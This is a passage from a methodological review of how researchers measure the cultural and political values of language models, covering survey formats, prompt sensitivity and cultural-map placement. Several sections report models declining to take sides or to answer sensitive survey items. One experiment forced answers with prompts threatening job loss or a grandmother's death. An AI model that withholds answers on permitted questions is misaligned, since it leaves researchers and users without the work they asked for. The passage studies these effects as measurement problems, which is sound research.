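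Nationality matters, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. For nine of the ten models, country alone accounted for 15 to 28 percent of the differences in how well individuals matched the model. For Mistral Large, it accounted for 7 percent. Country and all 15 characteristics together accounted for 28 to 43 percent. Some of the rest is probably noise in how people answer surveys, but much of it must be disagreement among people who share a country and these characteristics. A model that is "closest to Swedes" is closest on average, so the label is a poor guide to whether a particular Swede would agree with the model.

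How much country matters also depends on the questions. The survey includes 21 items based on Schwartz's theory of basic values. Each describes a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and asks how similar the respondent is to that person. On these items, country explained much less of the variation for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader questions may partly capture a country's political climate and media. GlobalOpinionQA's questions are heavily political, so it may show larger national differences than a test of basic values would.

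Training a model to match a country can make the loss of variety worse. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small open models on World Values Survey answers and had them answer in the role of people from 14 countries who were described to them. Every model matched real respondents better after tuning, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But the answers for people from different countries became more alike. The average difference between countries is 37.9 points among real respondents. It was at least 17.5 points in the original models and fell below 11 in all of them after tuning. The tuned models also chose the most common human answer more often than people do. The match score compares individual answers, so a model can raise it by choosing the majority's answer, or a middle option, for nearly everyone.

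## Removing the fixed answer options

GlobalOpinionQA, like most of the tests so far, gives the model a list of answers. People seldom question chatbots that way, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined this problem by gradually loosening the format. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Their answers place them on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

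Twelve earlier papers had already given this test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick an option, and none had established that other wordings would give the same result. Röttger and colleagues tested ten models in January 2024: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B, and two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models are long outdated, but researchers still use the formats the study tested.

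### What models did when nobody forced them

In the first experiment, the prompt listed the four options but did not tell the model to choose one. An answer counted as valid if it picked exactly one option. Mistral 7B v0.1 gave valid answers to 75.8 percent of the propositions, Mistral 7B v0.2 to 71.0 percent, Llama 2 13B to 45.2 percent and Llama 2 7B to 6.5 percent. One version of GPT-3.5 gave a single valid answer. The other version of GPT-3.5, both versions of GPT-4, and Zephyr gave none.

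Two of the researchers then read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but only 6 were outright refusals. Another 63 gave arguments for both sides, and 22 argued for one side. The software discarded even these 22 because they did not name an option.

The ten models then received four prompts, each more forceful than the last. The first told the model to answer only with the option's label, and the second added that it had to pick one. The third added "or I will lose my job", and the fourth also threatened the death of the user's grandmother. Mistral 7B v0.1 gave a valid answer every time under all four prompts, and the GPT-3.5 models did so at least 80.6 percent of the time. The Llama 2 models followed the first two prompts but stopped giving valid answers when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers under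 any prompt. A study that used only one of these prompts for all ten models would have compared complete questionnaires from some models with almost no answers from others.

Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only when forced to choose, the side it takes is poor evidence about the model. I think this is a little too strong, since a forced choice could still reveal a steady leaning. Whether it does depends on how consistently the model makes the same choice when the wording changes.

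### Ten wordings of the same request

The researchers reworded the opening question in ten ways and tested the two models that had given the most valid answers, Mistral 7B v0.1 and the newer GPT-3.5. For example, "What is your opinion on the following proposition" became "What is your view on the following proposition". The answer options and the threat of job loss stayed the same.

GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions, agreeing under at least one wording of the prompt and disagreeing under another. Mistral did so on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

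Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under every wording, but their positions moved. GPT-3.5 went from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) between its two most distant wordings, and Mistral from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). Röttger and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 as 117.1 percent more left-leaning at one end than at the other. That percentage is large only because the starting point is close to zero, and the shift is 1.7 points on an axis that runs from −10 to 10. They also note that both models moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. Each movement is about 3 points in a straight line, so the chart must have placed the two candidates closer together than that, which many readers would not expect. The contradictions on single propositions are more worrying than these shifts.

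### An opinion piece in place of a list

For the last experiment, the researchers removed the options and asked for free text, such as a blog post giving the model's opinion on the proposition. They still told the model to take a clear stance rather than stay neutral. GPT-4 then labeled each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. Its labels matched those of human readers on 99 of 100 texts by Mistral and on all 100 by GPT-3.5.

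GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 propositions under most of the multiple-choice prompts but disagreed with them under most of the open ones. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. A general tendency to agree with listed propositions, to disagree in essays, or both, would explain this better than the open format simply letting the models express their politics more accurately, which would probably have produced some movement in both directions. In the sample that people labeled, 79 percent of the texts disagreed with the proposition.

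Röttger and colleagues also report that the open answers were more right-leaning and more libertarian. Six of GPT-3.5's 19 reversals and 10 of Mistral's 23 were on economic propositions, and of these, 4 (66.6 percent) and 7 (70.0 percent) went from left to right. Each model had 13 reversals on social propositions, of which 11 (84.6 percent) for GPT-3.5 and 9 (69.2 percent) for Mistral went toward the libertarian end. If each reversal were equally likely to go either way, at least four of six would go to the right about a third of the time. And because every reversal went from agreement to disagreement, its direction on the compass depends entirely on how the proposition was worded. A model that merely disagreed more often would move to the right whenever it rejected a left-wing proposition it had previously accepted.

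The open answers were also unstable. GPT-3.5 agreed with 13 propositions under some of the ten open prompts and disagreed with them under others, and Mistral did the same for 10 propositions. Both counts are lower than with the listed options, though a model that disagrees with nearly everything has fewer chances to contradict itself.

### Four formats and three countries

An open format could still be better for measuring cultural alignment, even if it is also unstable. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, conclude that it is. They had GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1 answer ten WVS questions and Hofstede's questionnaire for Germany, Bangladesh and the United States, in four formats:

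- forced closed: the model must pick a listed option;
- forced reversed: the same, with the options in reverse order;
- forced open-ended: the model must answer, but in its own words;
- fully unconstrained: the model has no list and no pressure to choose.

Reversing a list does not make it any less constraining, so the second format is really a check on the first.

The WVS answers receive two scores. The hard score counts only exact matches with the human answer, while the soft score gives partial credit for close answers. If the human answer is 8 on a ten-point scale, a model that answers 7 gets a hard score of zero and a soft score of most of a point. For Hofstede's questionnaire, the researchers calculate the six dimension scores from the model's answers and correlate them with the country's actual scores.

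GPT-4o, one of the five models under test, converted the free answers into numbers. Two of the researchers independently checked its ratings without knowing which model had written each answer, and settled their differences by discussion. On the WVS, they and GPT-4o disagreed mainly about homosexuality, abortion and the importance of God, which make up a large part of the ten-question test. GPT-4o readily rated hedged answers from 1 to 10, while the researchers often found it hard to decide on a number.

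The WVS results only partly support the conclusion. Llama 3.3 came closer to the German and American answers in the unconstrained format, but the closed formats did about as well for Bangladesh and for the Philippines, which the researchers added as a check. Simply reversing the options improved the soft score by 3 to 15 percent in most cases, so a gain from removing them has to be larger than that to mean much. Most of the WVS figures for prompts in Bengali are unusable because they repeat the English figures shifted by one column.

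The Hofstede results are easier to examine. Averaging the paper's correlations over the five models, with English prompts, gives this:

| Country | Closed | Reversed | Forced open-ended | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Bangladesh | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| United States | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Removing the options helped a great deal for the United States. For Germany, the correlation went from negative to nearly zero, and for Bangladesh, removing the options made no difference or made things worse.

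Kabir and colleagues report that one of the two open formats did best in 20 of 30 cases (66.67 percent). But the 30 cases include the American results twice, once under English and once under the country's native language, which is also English. Counting them once leaves 15 of 25: all five for the United States, seven of ten for Germany and three of ten for Bangladesh.

The paper also notes that only the open formats produced statistically significant correlations between a model's scores and a country's. Without the duplicates, three of the 50 correlations are significant, and a 5 percent threshold would produce two or three by chance. Another analysis correlates the scores for each dimension across the countries. With only three countries, a random ranking has a one in six chance of being correct, yet the paper marks these perfect correlations as significant.

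Kabir and colleagues found a pattern in the answers that GPT-4o could not rate. Models often avoided a definite position on God and abortion when answering for Germany or the United States, writing for example that faith is a private matter, but never did so for Bangladesh or the Philippines. The researchers think this accurately reflects secular, individualist societies, and that a list of options would have hidden it. They may be right, but many Germans and Americans hold definite views on abortion and give them to interviewers. The evasions could equally be the chat models' usual caution, which weakens when the prompt specifies a more religious country. Comparing how often people in each country decline to answer these survey questions would help to decide between these explanations.

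On this evidence, the looser formats improve alignment with American answers, and perhaps German ones, but there is no general rule.

### Fairly consistent models

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found much less instability in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They used GPT-4 to write more than 8,000 questions, counting translations, on over 300 topics. They then put the questions to GPT-4o and several open models, including Llama 3 70B, both with answer options and as requests for free text. Their measure of inconsistency, which is related to the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0 when all answers agree and about 0.46 when a model switches completely between two options.

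Llama 3 70B had an average inconsistency score of 0.19 across related questions on one topic, such as whether euthanasia is moral and whether it should be legal. The 84 people who answered the same kind of questions averaged 0.29, where a lower score means more consistent answers. Llama 3 was perfectly consistent on women's rights but scored about 0.4 on euthanasia. Some inconsistency is reasonable in both people and models, since someone can oppose euthanasia and still want it to be legal. Large models were also at least as consistent as people when the researchers only reworded a question.

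Moore and colleagues found the models fairly consistent across the two formats as well, although most were somewhat less consistent in free text. Across related questions, Yi 34B was 27 percent more consistent with options than without, a Japanese model from Stability AI was 57 percent more consistent, and Llama 2 was 20 percent less consistent. These percentages compare consistency within each format, so a model could score well on both and still support euthanasia in one and oppose it in the other. The direct comparison of formats is therefore more relevant, but it has no human baseline. The options test also used the probabilities of the option letters, which may differ from what a chat model would write.

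Röttger and colleagues likely got such different results partly because Mistral 7B is much smaller than the models for which Moore and colleagues claim consistency, which have at least 34 billion parameters. The way of counting is another likely reason, as a newer study helps to show.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared factual questions with questions about beliefs. They gave models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families three sets of questions with correct answers and three without: the Political Compass, a collection of psychological questionnaires called ValueBench, and WVS items. For each question and each type of change to the prompt, consistency is the share of variants that produce the model's most common answer:

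C = max n(y) / N

Here n(y) is the number of variants that lead to answer y, and N is the number of valid variants. Consistency averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for beliefs across all the changes.

| Change to the prompt | Factual | Belief | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
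| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Near synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

A paraphrase consistency of 0.888 and contradictions on 23 of 62 propositions could describe the same model, though the first figure looks far better. Suppose a model gives the same answer under all ten wordings for 39 propositions and splits seven to three on the other 23. Its average consistency is then (39 × 1 + 23 × 0.7) / 62, or 0.889. The count makes the model look less consistent because it includes every proposition with any contradiction. The average matters to a researcher who asks each question once, because it gives the chance of getting the model's usual answer.

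The order of the options is a much bigger problem than the wording. If each option were placed first once, a model that always chose the first of four options would have a consistency of 0.25, and the consistency for belief questions is not much higher, at 0.328. A single forced answer may therefore depend heavily on the model's preference for a position in the list, and removing the list eliminates this problem.

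There are at least two possible reasons why models' answers are less stable on belief questions than on factual ones. Kamal and colleagues suggest that models may treat small changes in a survey question as hints about how to respond. A simpler possibility is that models are more certain of the factual answers, so small changes are less likely to alter which answer they choose. Comparing belief and factual questions on which the model is equally certain would distinguish between these explanations. Kamal and colleagues used only forced choices, so their results do not show whether free answers are more stable.

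### When the answer gets longer

Researchers who use free text must also decide how much of it to ask for. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) tested the base and chat versions of five small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For short answers, the models chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps taking your food. Each action comes with a set of values, like honesty or privacy. Nair and Wang then estimated the strength of 301 values from the choices, using an algorithm designed to rate players in online team games and treating each dilemma as a match between two teams of values.

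For long answers, the models had to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the dilemma and put those based on their preferred values first. GPT-4o labeled the values in each argument. A value's score is the negative of the average position at which it first appears, as a fraction of the list's length. For example, if privacy first appears in the second of ten arguments in one answer and in the fifth of ten in another, its average position is 0.35 and its score is −0.35.

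The values that ranked high in the models' choices were only weakly related to those that came early in their arguments. Chat models were somewhat more consistent than base models. Besides length, the two tests differ in how they measure values. The first uses a model's decisions, while the second uses the order of its arguments and relies on a small model following an instruction about that order. A model might also begin with the most obvious consideration or with a concession to the other side.

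Comparing the lists with each other avoids this difficulty because only the number of arguments changes. These correlations were also weak, although lists of 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than with lists of 5. Some of this variation would have appeared even at a fixed length, since the models' rankings also varied across ten answers to the same prompt. Even so, a study that infers a model's values from its essays should state their length and ideally test a second one.

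### What an open answer costs

The best argument for open answers is that a fixed list may not contain what the model would have written. Chetvergov and colleagues had models respond freely to a situation, then later offered them a choice between their own earlier answer and a prepared one. On a scale from −1 (always the prepared answer) to 1 (always its own), the median was 0.79, and all 17 model configurations with enough valid data chose their own answers more often. Familiar style may partly explain this, but the prepared options were clearly a poor substitute for the models' own answers.

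Without fixed options, a person or a model has to interpret each answer. GPT-4 did this almost perfectly for Röttger and colleagues, but the models that wrote those answers had been told to take a clear stance, and there were only three labels. Identifying the values behind an answer is much harder. Of the automatic scorers that Chetvergov and colleagues compared, one found no values in almost half of the free answers, while another found several in nearly every one. The human readers who labeled 200 answers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.4, so the task is hard for people too.

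Many open answers also take no side. *Rethinking AI cultural alignment* (2025) compares several ways of questioning GPT-4o. Between 29 percent (United States) and 40 percent (China) of the outputs for scenario questions were unclassifiable, compared with less than 5 percent for the other question styles. Didenko and colleagues mention that in a spot check for an earlier benchmark, five of six free answers from GPT-4 were balanced.

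Leaving such answers out makes a model's score too high if it avoids the questions on which it differs most from a population. Counting them as neutral can affect how consistent the model appears. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the preferences that models state with those their choices reveal. The two agreed much better when models could answer neutrally about their stated preferences but had to choose in the second test than when they had to choose in both. When models could answer neutrally in both tests, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

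It is therefore safer to report both how often a model takes a side and which side it then takes. Suppose that 30 of 100 free answers support a proposal, 10 oppose it and 60 do neither. Support is then 30 percent of all answers, but 75 percent of those that take a side. A second model that supports the proposal in 75 answers and opposes it in 25 would have the same 75 percent figure. Its users would still get very different answers, because it takes a side every time and the first model does so in only 40 of 100 answers.

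## Placing models on a map of world cultures

Researchers can place a model on the Inglehart–Welzel map, near countries such as Finland or Jordan, using its answers to ten forced-choice questions, which are easier to convert to numbers than an essay. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) did this for five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. *PNAS Nexus* published the study in 2024, and later studies have reused its procedure.

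### From ten answers to a position

Tao and colleagues gave each model the ten survey questions behind the map. The prompt began "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question" and ended with an instruction to reply only with a number or an option. Nine other versions replaced "average human being" with phrases such as "typical person" or "world citizen". The researchers set the temperature to 0, so they ran each version once. They gave GPT-3 only the first version because OpenAI withdrew the model before they could try the others.

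Most of the answers are simple ratings, such as how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10. The two indices, post-materialism and autonomy, combine choices from a list. For post-materialism, the model picks two of four national goals, and its score depends on how many are post-materialist (having more say in government decisions, protecting free speech) rather than about order or prices. For autonomy, the model picks up to five of eleven qualities that children should learn at home, but only independence, determination, religious faith and obedience affect the score.

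Because the scales differ, the researchers standardize each answer xⱼ, using the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of the human answers to question j:

zⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

Principal component analysis then supplies the weights for combining the ten standardized answers. Tao and colleagues ran it on 393,536 survey responses from 112 countries and territories, collected between 2005 and 2022. They kept the first two components and applied a varimax rotation, which turns the axes so that each question counts mainly toward one of them. If aⱼ and bⱼ are the resulting weights, the position is

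horizontal = 1.81 × Σⱼ aⱼzⱼ + 0.38

vertical = 1.61 × Σⱼ bⱼzⱼ − 0.01

Higher scores mean more self-expression on the horizontal axis and more secular-rational values on the vertical one. The four constants come from the World Values Survey's instructions and only set the map's scale. The two components account for 39 percent of the variation in the human answers, so the map omits most of the differences between respondents.

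As an example with invented numbers, suppose people rate the justifiability of homosexuality at 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the question has a horizontal weight of 0.25. A model that answers 10 has a z of 2, so this question moves it 1.81 × 0.25 × 2, or about 0.9 units, to the right.

A country's position is an average over its respondents. If 60 percent of them answered 10 and 40 percent answered 1, their average of 6.4 would move the country 0.36 units to the right. A model that gave 10 a probability of 0.6 and 1 a probability of 0.4 would answer 10 every time at temperature 0, and would move 0.9 units. Using temperature-0 answers therefore tends to exaggerate a model's leanings relative to a country's.

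Sampling does not necessarily solve this, because a chat model's answers vary so little. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) placed 2,000 simulated respondents per prompt on the map. Many landed on the same points, while real respondents were much more spread out. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) instead asked for a verbalized distribution, used its average, and gave the questions on each axis equal weight. This procedure treats models and countries more alike, but a verbalized distribution is a model's estimate of a population, not its own answer.

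### Results for five GPT models

All five models leaned toward self-expression and were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-4-turbo was 0.21 from the Netherlands, and GPT-3.5-turbo was 0.24 from Sweden. Jordan was the farthest country from these three models and from GPT-4.

The models differed more on the vertical axis, with no trend over time. Tao and colleagues describe GPT-4o as more secular and GPT-4-turbo as more traditional, but the difference can't be large. GPT-4o was 0.45 units from Switzerland and GPT-4-turbo was 0.28, so the two models were at most 0.73 units apart.

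The paper offers three possible reasons for the shared lean: the English prompts, the skewed training text, and the values of a development team based in the United States. The study tested only one company's models and prompted them only in English, so it could not separate the effects of these three factors.

### A replication with twelve models

In August 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the test with twelve models, including four Chinese ones and AceGPT 7B, which its developers trained further on Arabic text. They combined the ten descriptions of the respondent with three tones to make 30 prompts. The standard tone keeps the original wording, the friendly tone adds phrases like "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the combative tone adds an instruction to answer "directly and decisively". They also ran the first standard prompt with ten random seeds. Each model therefore had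 40 runs per question, for a total of 4,800 runs across the ten questions and twelve models.

Their map covers the 88 countries with complete data, and they built it from country averages instead of individual responses. Country averages vary less than individual responses, so dividing by the standard deviation between countries makes the same answer count as more extreme. Coordinates from the two studies are therefore not strictly comparable.

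All ten models that received a position fell on the self-expression side in the standard tone. GPT-4o was at (3.66, 0.18), 0.45 units from the reference point of (3.35, 0.50) that Nguyen and Ahmad take from the earlier study. They describe this point in one place as the average of the GPT models and in another as GPT-4o. The average of the ten models is also close to the reference point, but individual models range from 0.88 to 6.05 horizontally and from −1.72 to 3.96 vertically. Two sizes of the same Chinese model, Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B, are 4.8 units apart.

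### The noise-to-signal ratio

Nguyen and Ahmad wanted to know whether such differences between models are larger than the noise in each model's answers. For each model and question, they calculate

ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers over the ten seeds, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation over the 30 prompts. σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to the question. Despite its name, it involves no human cultures, only differences between models. A ratio above 1 means that the noise exceeds these differences, and Nguyen and Ahmad count it as a failure.

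Suppose a model's ratings of the importance of God have a standard deviation of 0.5 across seeds and 1.0 across prompts, while the models' average ratings have a standard deviation of 2.0. The ratio is (0.5 + 1.0) / 2.0 = 0.75, so the model passes.

In the real data, the ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42 percent). Three more pairs had no ratio because of refusals. The median was 0.87, and the highest was 5.56, for AceGPT on abortion. The coordinates in the table are for the standard tone.

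| Model | Horizontal | Vertical | Median ratio | Questions above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 0.25 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi 6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 0.99 | 5 of 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 1.54 | 7 of 10 |
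| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 1.10 | 5 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | none | 1.34 | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT 7B | none | none | 0.93 | 4 of 9 |

Changing only the prompt's tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 map units, which is comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen 2.5 3B by at most 0.11. Mistral's ratings of the importance of God, on a scale from 1 to 10, had a standard deviation of 3.74 over the prompts, which requires answers near both ends of the scale. Mistral gave a usable answer to this question under only 18 of the 30 prompts, so some of its movement may depend on which prompts produced an answer.

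Llama 3.1 8B has no position on the map because it gave no usable answer on homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts. AceGPT has none because it never answered the question about national pride. These gaps depend partly on the temperature, which was 0 for the 30 prompts. In the seed test, which used temperature 1, AceGPT answered the pride question five times out of ten, and Llama answered the homosexuality question three times out of ten.

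Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the missing answers to safety training, which makes models decline the sensitive questions that best distinguish cultures. That is plausible for Llama, but AceGPT also gave a usable answer about happiness, not an especially sensitive subject, under only 6 of the 30 prompts. It may have replied that a program has no feelings, or written something the software could not read.

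### Testing the ratio

The ratio depends heavily on how much the models in the study differ from one another. If the models' averages in the invented example had a standard deviation of 1.0 instead of 2.0, the ratio would be 1.5 and the model would fail, even though its own answers were just as steady. Adding one very unusual model to the study could make all the others look more reliable.

A precise measurement can fail simply because the models are similar. Phi-3 Mini came close to the limit on the autonomy index, although its answer was the same under all 30 prompts and its standard deviation over the seeds was only 0.32, which is what ten answers produce when nine are identical and one differs by a point. The ratio was still 0.89 because the models' averages on this index had a standard deviation of only 0.36.

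An unstable answer can also pass. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different rating for homosexuality than it first had under 25 of the 29 other prompts, and its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.23. Its ratio was only 0.57 because the models differed so much from one another on this question.

If the effects of seed and wording are independent, adding the two standard deviations overstates the noise. The variances add instead, so the combined noise is √(σ_seed² + σ_prompt²), which is 1.12 in the invented example rather than 1.5. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge this and chose the sum as a cautious upper limit. Recalculating the ratios this way from the rounded figures in their appendix reduces the failures from 49 to about 37, or 32 percent of all pairs. Half of the change comes from national pride, where six of the seven failing models would pass, two of them narrowly.

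Seed noise, on the other hand, is probably underestimated for the commercial models. Claude's is zero on every question because Anthropic's service has no seed setting and the researchers ran the model at deterministic settings. The median ratios, 0.46 for commercial models and 1.05 for open ones, are therefore a poor guide to which type is steadier. For the two GPT models, noise may also be overstated. The paper describes them as running at their default temperature throughout, but defines σ_prompt at temperature 0. If they ran at the default, the differences between prompts already include random variation, and adding σ_seed counts it twice.

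The ratio also describes a single answer, while the positions in the table are averages over ten wordings. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains how to account for this with generalizability theory, a statistical method for separating sources of error. Kishore applies it to models that grade language learners' writing, but the arithmetic carries over. If each wording gets one random draw, the reliability of an average over n wordings is

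σ_culture² / (σ_culture² + (σ_seed² + σ_prompt²) / n)

In the invented example, this value is 0.76 for one wording and 0.97 for ten. The same calculation, applied to the appendix data with ten wordings, puts the noise above the signal in only one of the 117 pairs, AceGPT on abortion. The calculation assumes that every wording yields a usable answer and that the errors are independent.

That assumption fails for tone, which can shift all ten wordings in the same direction. Averaging them gives a stable estimate of how the model answers in that tone, but a friendly or combative prompt could still change the result. Researchers would need to average over several tones as well. Repeating the same prompt would help less than varying it. In Kishore's simulated data, five runs of one prompt raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while one run of each of four prompts raised it to 0.84.

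### A shared direction, but few exact positions

The lean toward self-expression is well supported for English prompts. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) followed the original procedure with five open models from Meta, Google and OpenAI. All five fell close together toward the self-expression end, and the differences between them were small compared with those between countries. These results may be less scattered than Nguyen and Ahmad's partly because the models are larger. All five have at least 20 billion parameters, while nine of Nguyen and Ahmad's twelve have 8 billion or fewer. Building the map from individual responses may also have reduced the scatter. The three small models that Dang and colleagues questioned directly also clustered toward self-expression and secular-rational values, though refusals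 and mid-scale answers affected their coordinates.

The lean also appears without survey questions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gave 21 models everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations, and had GPT-4o compare each free-form reply with a balanced one. In English, the models' scores fell almost entirely on the side of self-expression and secular-rational values. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted toward traditional and survival values. Because the scores are relative to a balanced reply, they support the direction of the lean but not any particular distance on the map.

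The cause is less clear, because all the prompts in Nguyen and Ahmad's study were in English, even for Chinese models. A Chinese model's lean toward self-expression may therefore reflect the prompt language as much as its training. A developer's location also does not reliably predict a model's values. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with survey respondents from the same three countries. None of the models matched its home country best, and the Chinese model's match with Chinese respondents was the worst of the nine model-country combinations.

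Some of the lean toward self-expression could also come from the scoring. The center of the map is close to the average human answer, which may not be the middle of the scale. Suppose people average 4 on a scale from 1 to 10, where high answers count toward self-expression. A program that picks numbers at random will average 5.5, which shifts its position on the map to the right. Placing such a program on the map would show how much of the lean can arise without any preference.

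Exact positions are much harder to defend. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, and a small change in tone could reverse that order or bring another country closer. Even a shift of one unit would leave it much nearer to Finland than to Jordan, so the broad comparison is safer than naming the nearest country. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend leaving out questions with a ratio above 1, but each model would then have a different set of questions and therefore a different map. More practically, they also recommend showing the uncertainty around each position, and choosing the opening instruction in advance while reporting results for at least one alternative.

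A few models do have stable positions under this procedure. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 3B have the lowest median ratios and are about 7 units apart, so noise probably doesn't explain the difference between them. Qwen 2.5 3B is so far toward the secular-rational end that it falls above the area shown in Nguyen and Ahmad's chart, and they mark it at the edge. Its answers to these ten questions are very consistent, but they don't resemble those of any culture near it on the map.

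## Do a model's answers form a coherent cultural profile?

Describing a model as having a cultural profile assumes more than that its answers are stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025) tested three common assumptions: that answers stay the same under trivial changes of format, that a model's similarity to a country on some issues predicts its similarity on others, and that a prompt can make a model answer as people in a given country do. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, usually at temperature 0 with three runs per question.

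### Reversing the list of answers

To test stability, Khan and colleagues varied the format of 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with four-point answer scales. They reversed the order of the options, so that 1 meant "very important" in one version and "not at all important" in the other, and asked for either the number or the full text of the answer. They then rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and compared the shift in the average with 0.114, their figure for the standard deviation between countries. The shift was often larger, so a change of format could move a model's average answer further than countries typically differ.

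Averaging over 180 questions cancels changes in opposite directions, so a large shift from reversing the list means a consistent bias toward one end of it. The paper's formula may understate this bias because it multiplies each format's average by that format's share of the answers before subtracting. If the shares are equal, this halves the difference, so a reported effect of 0.114 would mean that the average moved by 0.228.

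### Choosing between cover letters

The researchers also built a hiring test to measure values indirectly. For each of Hofstede's six dimensions, they told GPT-4o to rewrite 100 cover letters for technology jobs in two opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, while keeping the content and length the same. The five models then rated the letters in the resulting 600 pairs, and the researchers counted a preference for one version as a cultural preference.

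Khan and colleagues varied the procedure in four ways. The models either compared two letters or rated each one separately, and they used a scale of four, five or six points. They took the role of a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach, and gave their ratings with or without reasons. The table shows the effect sizes, with a dagger where p is below 0.05.

| Dimension | Compared or separate | Length of scale | Role | Reasons |
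|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069† | 0.293† | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.168† | 0.088† | 0.064 | 0.487† |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067† | 0.367† | 0.770† |
| Masculinity | 0.076† | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283† |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046† | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102† | 0.043† | 0.338† | 0.298 |

Fourteen of the 24 effects are significant, compared with about one expected by chance. But some of the changes were less trivial than the paper suggests.

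The effects of scale length could come from the rescaling alone. "Very likely" is the top answer on the four- and five-point scales, so it becomes 1.0. The six-point scale adds "extremely likely" above it, so "very likely" becomes 0.8. A model that answered "very likely" every time would show an effect of 0.094, larger than any in that column.

The role descriptions also contain values. The hiring manager works for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", which is a reason to favor a letter with a long-term outlook. Long-term orientation shows the largest role effect. The job applicant wants a position that suits personal "skills and career aspirations". A model that followed these descriptions would change its ratings between roles, so such changes need not be erratic.

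The largest effects come from asking for reasons, but the prompt for this is ambiguous. Its instructions call for reasons before the rating, while its template puts the rating first. A model that followed the template would give its rating and then justify it.

### From some dimensions to others

A model that resembles Japan on individualism and power distance may differ from it on other dimensions. To test whether a few dimensions predict the rest, Khan and colleagues clustered 65 countries using human scores on all six Hofstede dimensions, then again using every smaller set of dimensions. They used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well each new grouping matched the original. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree no more than expected by chance.

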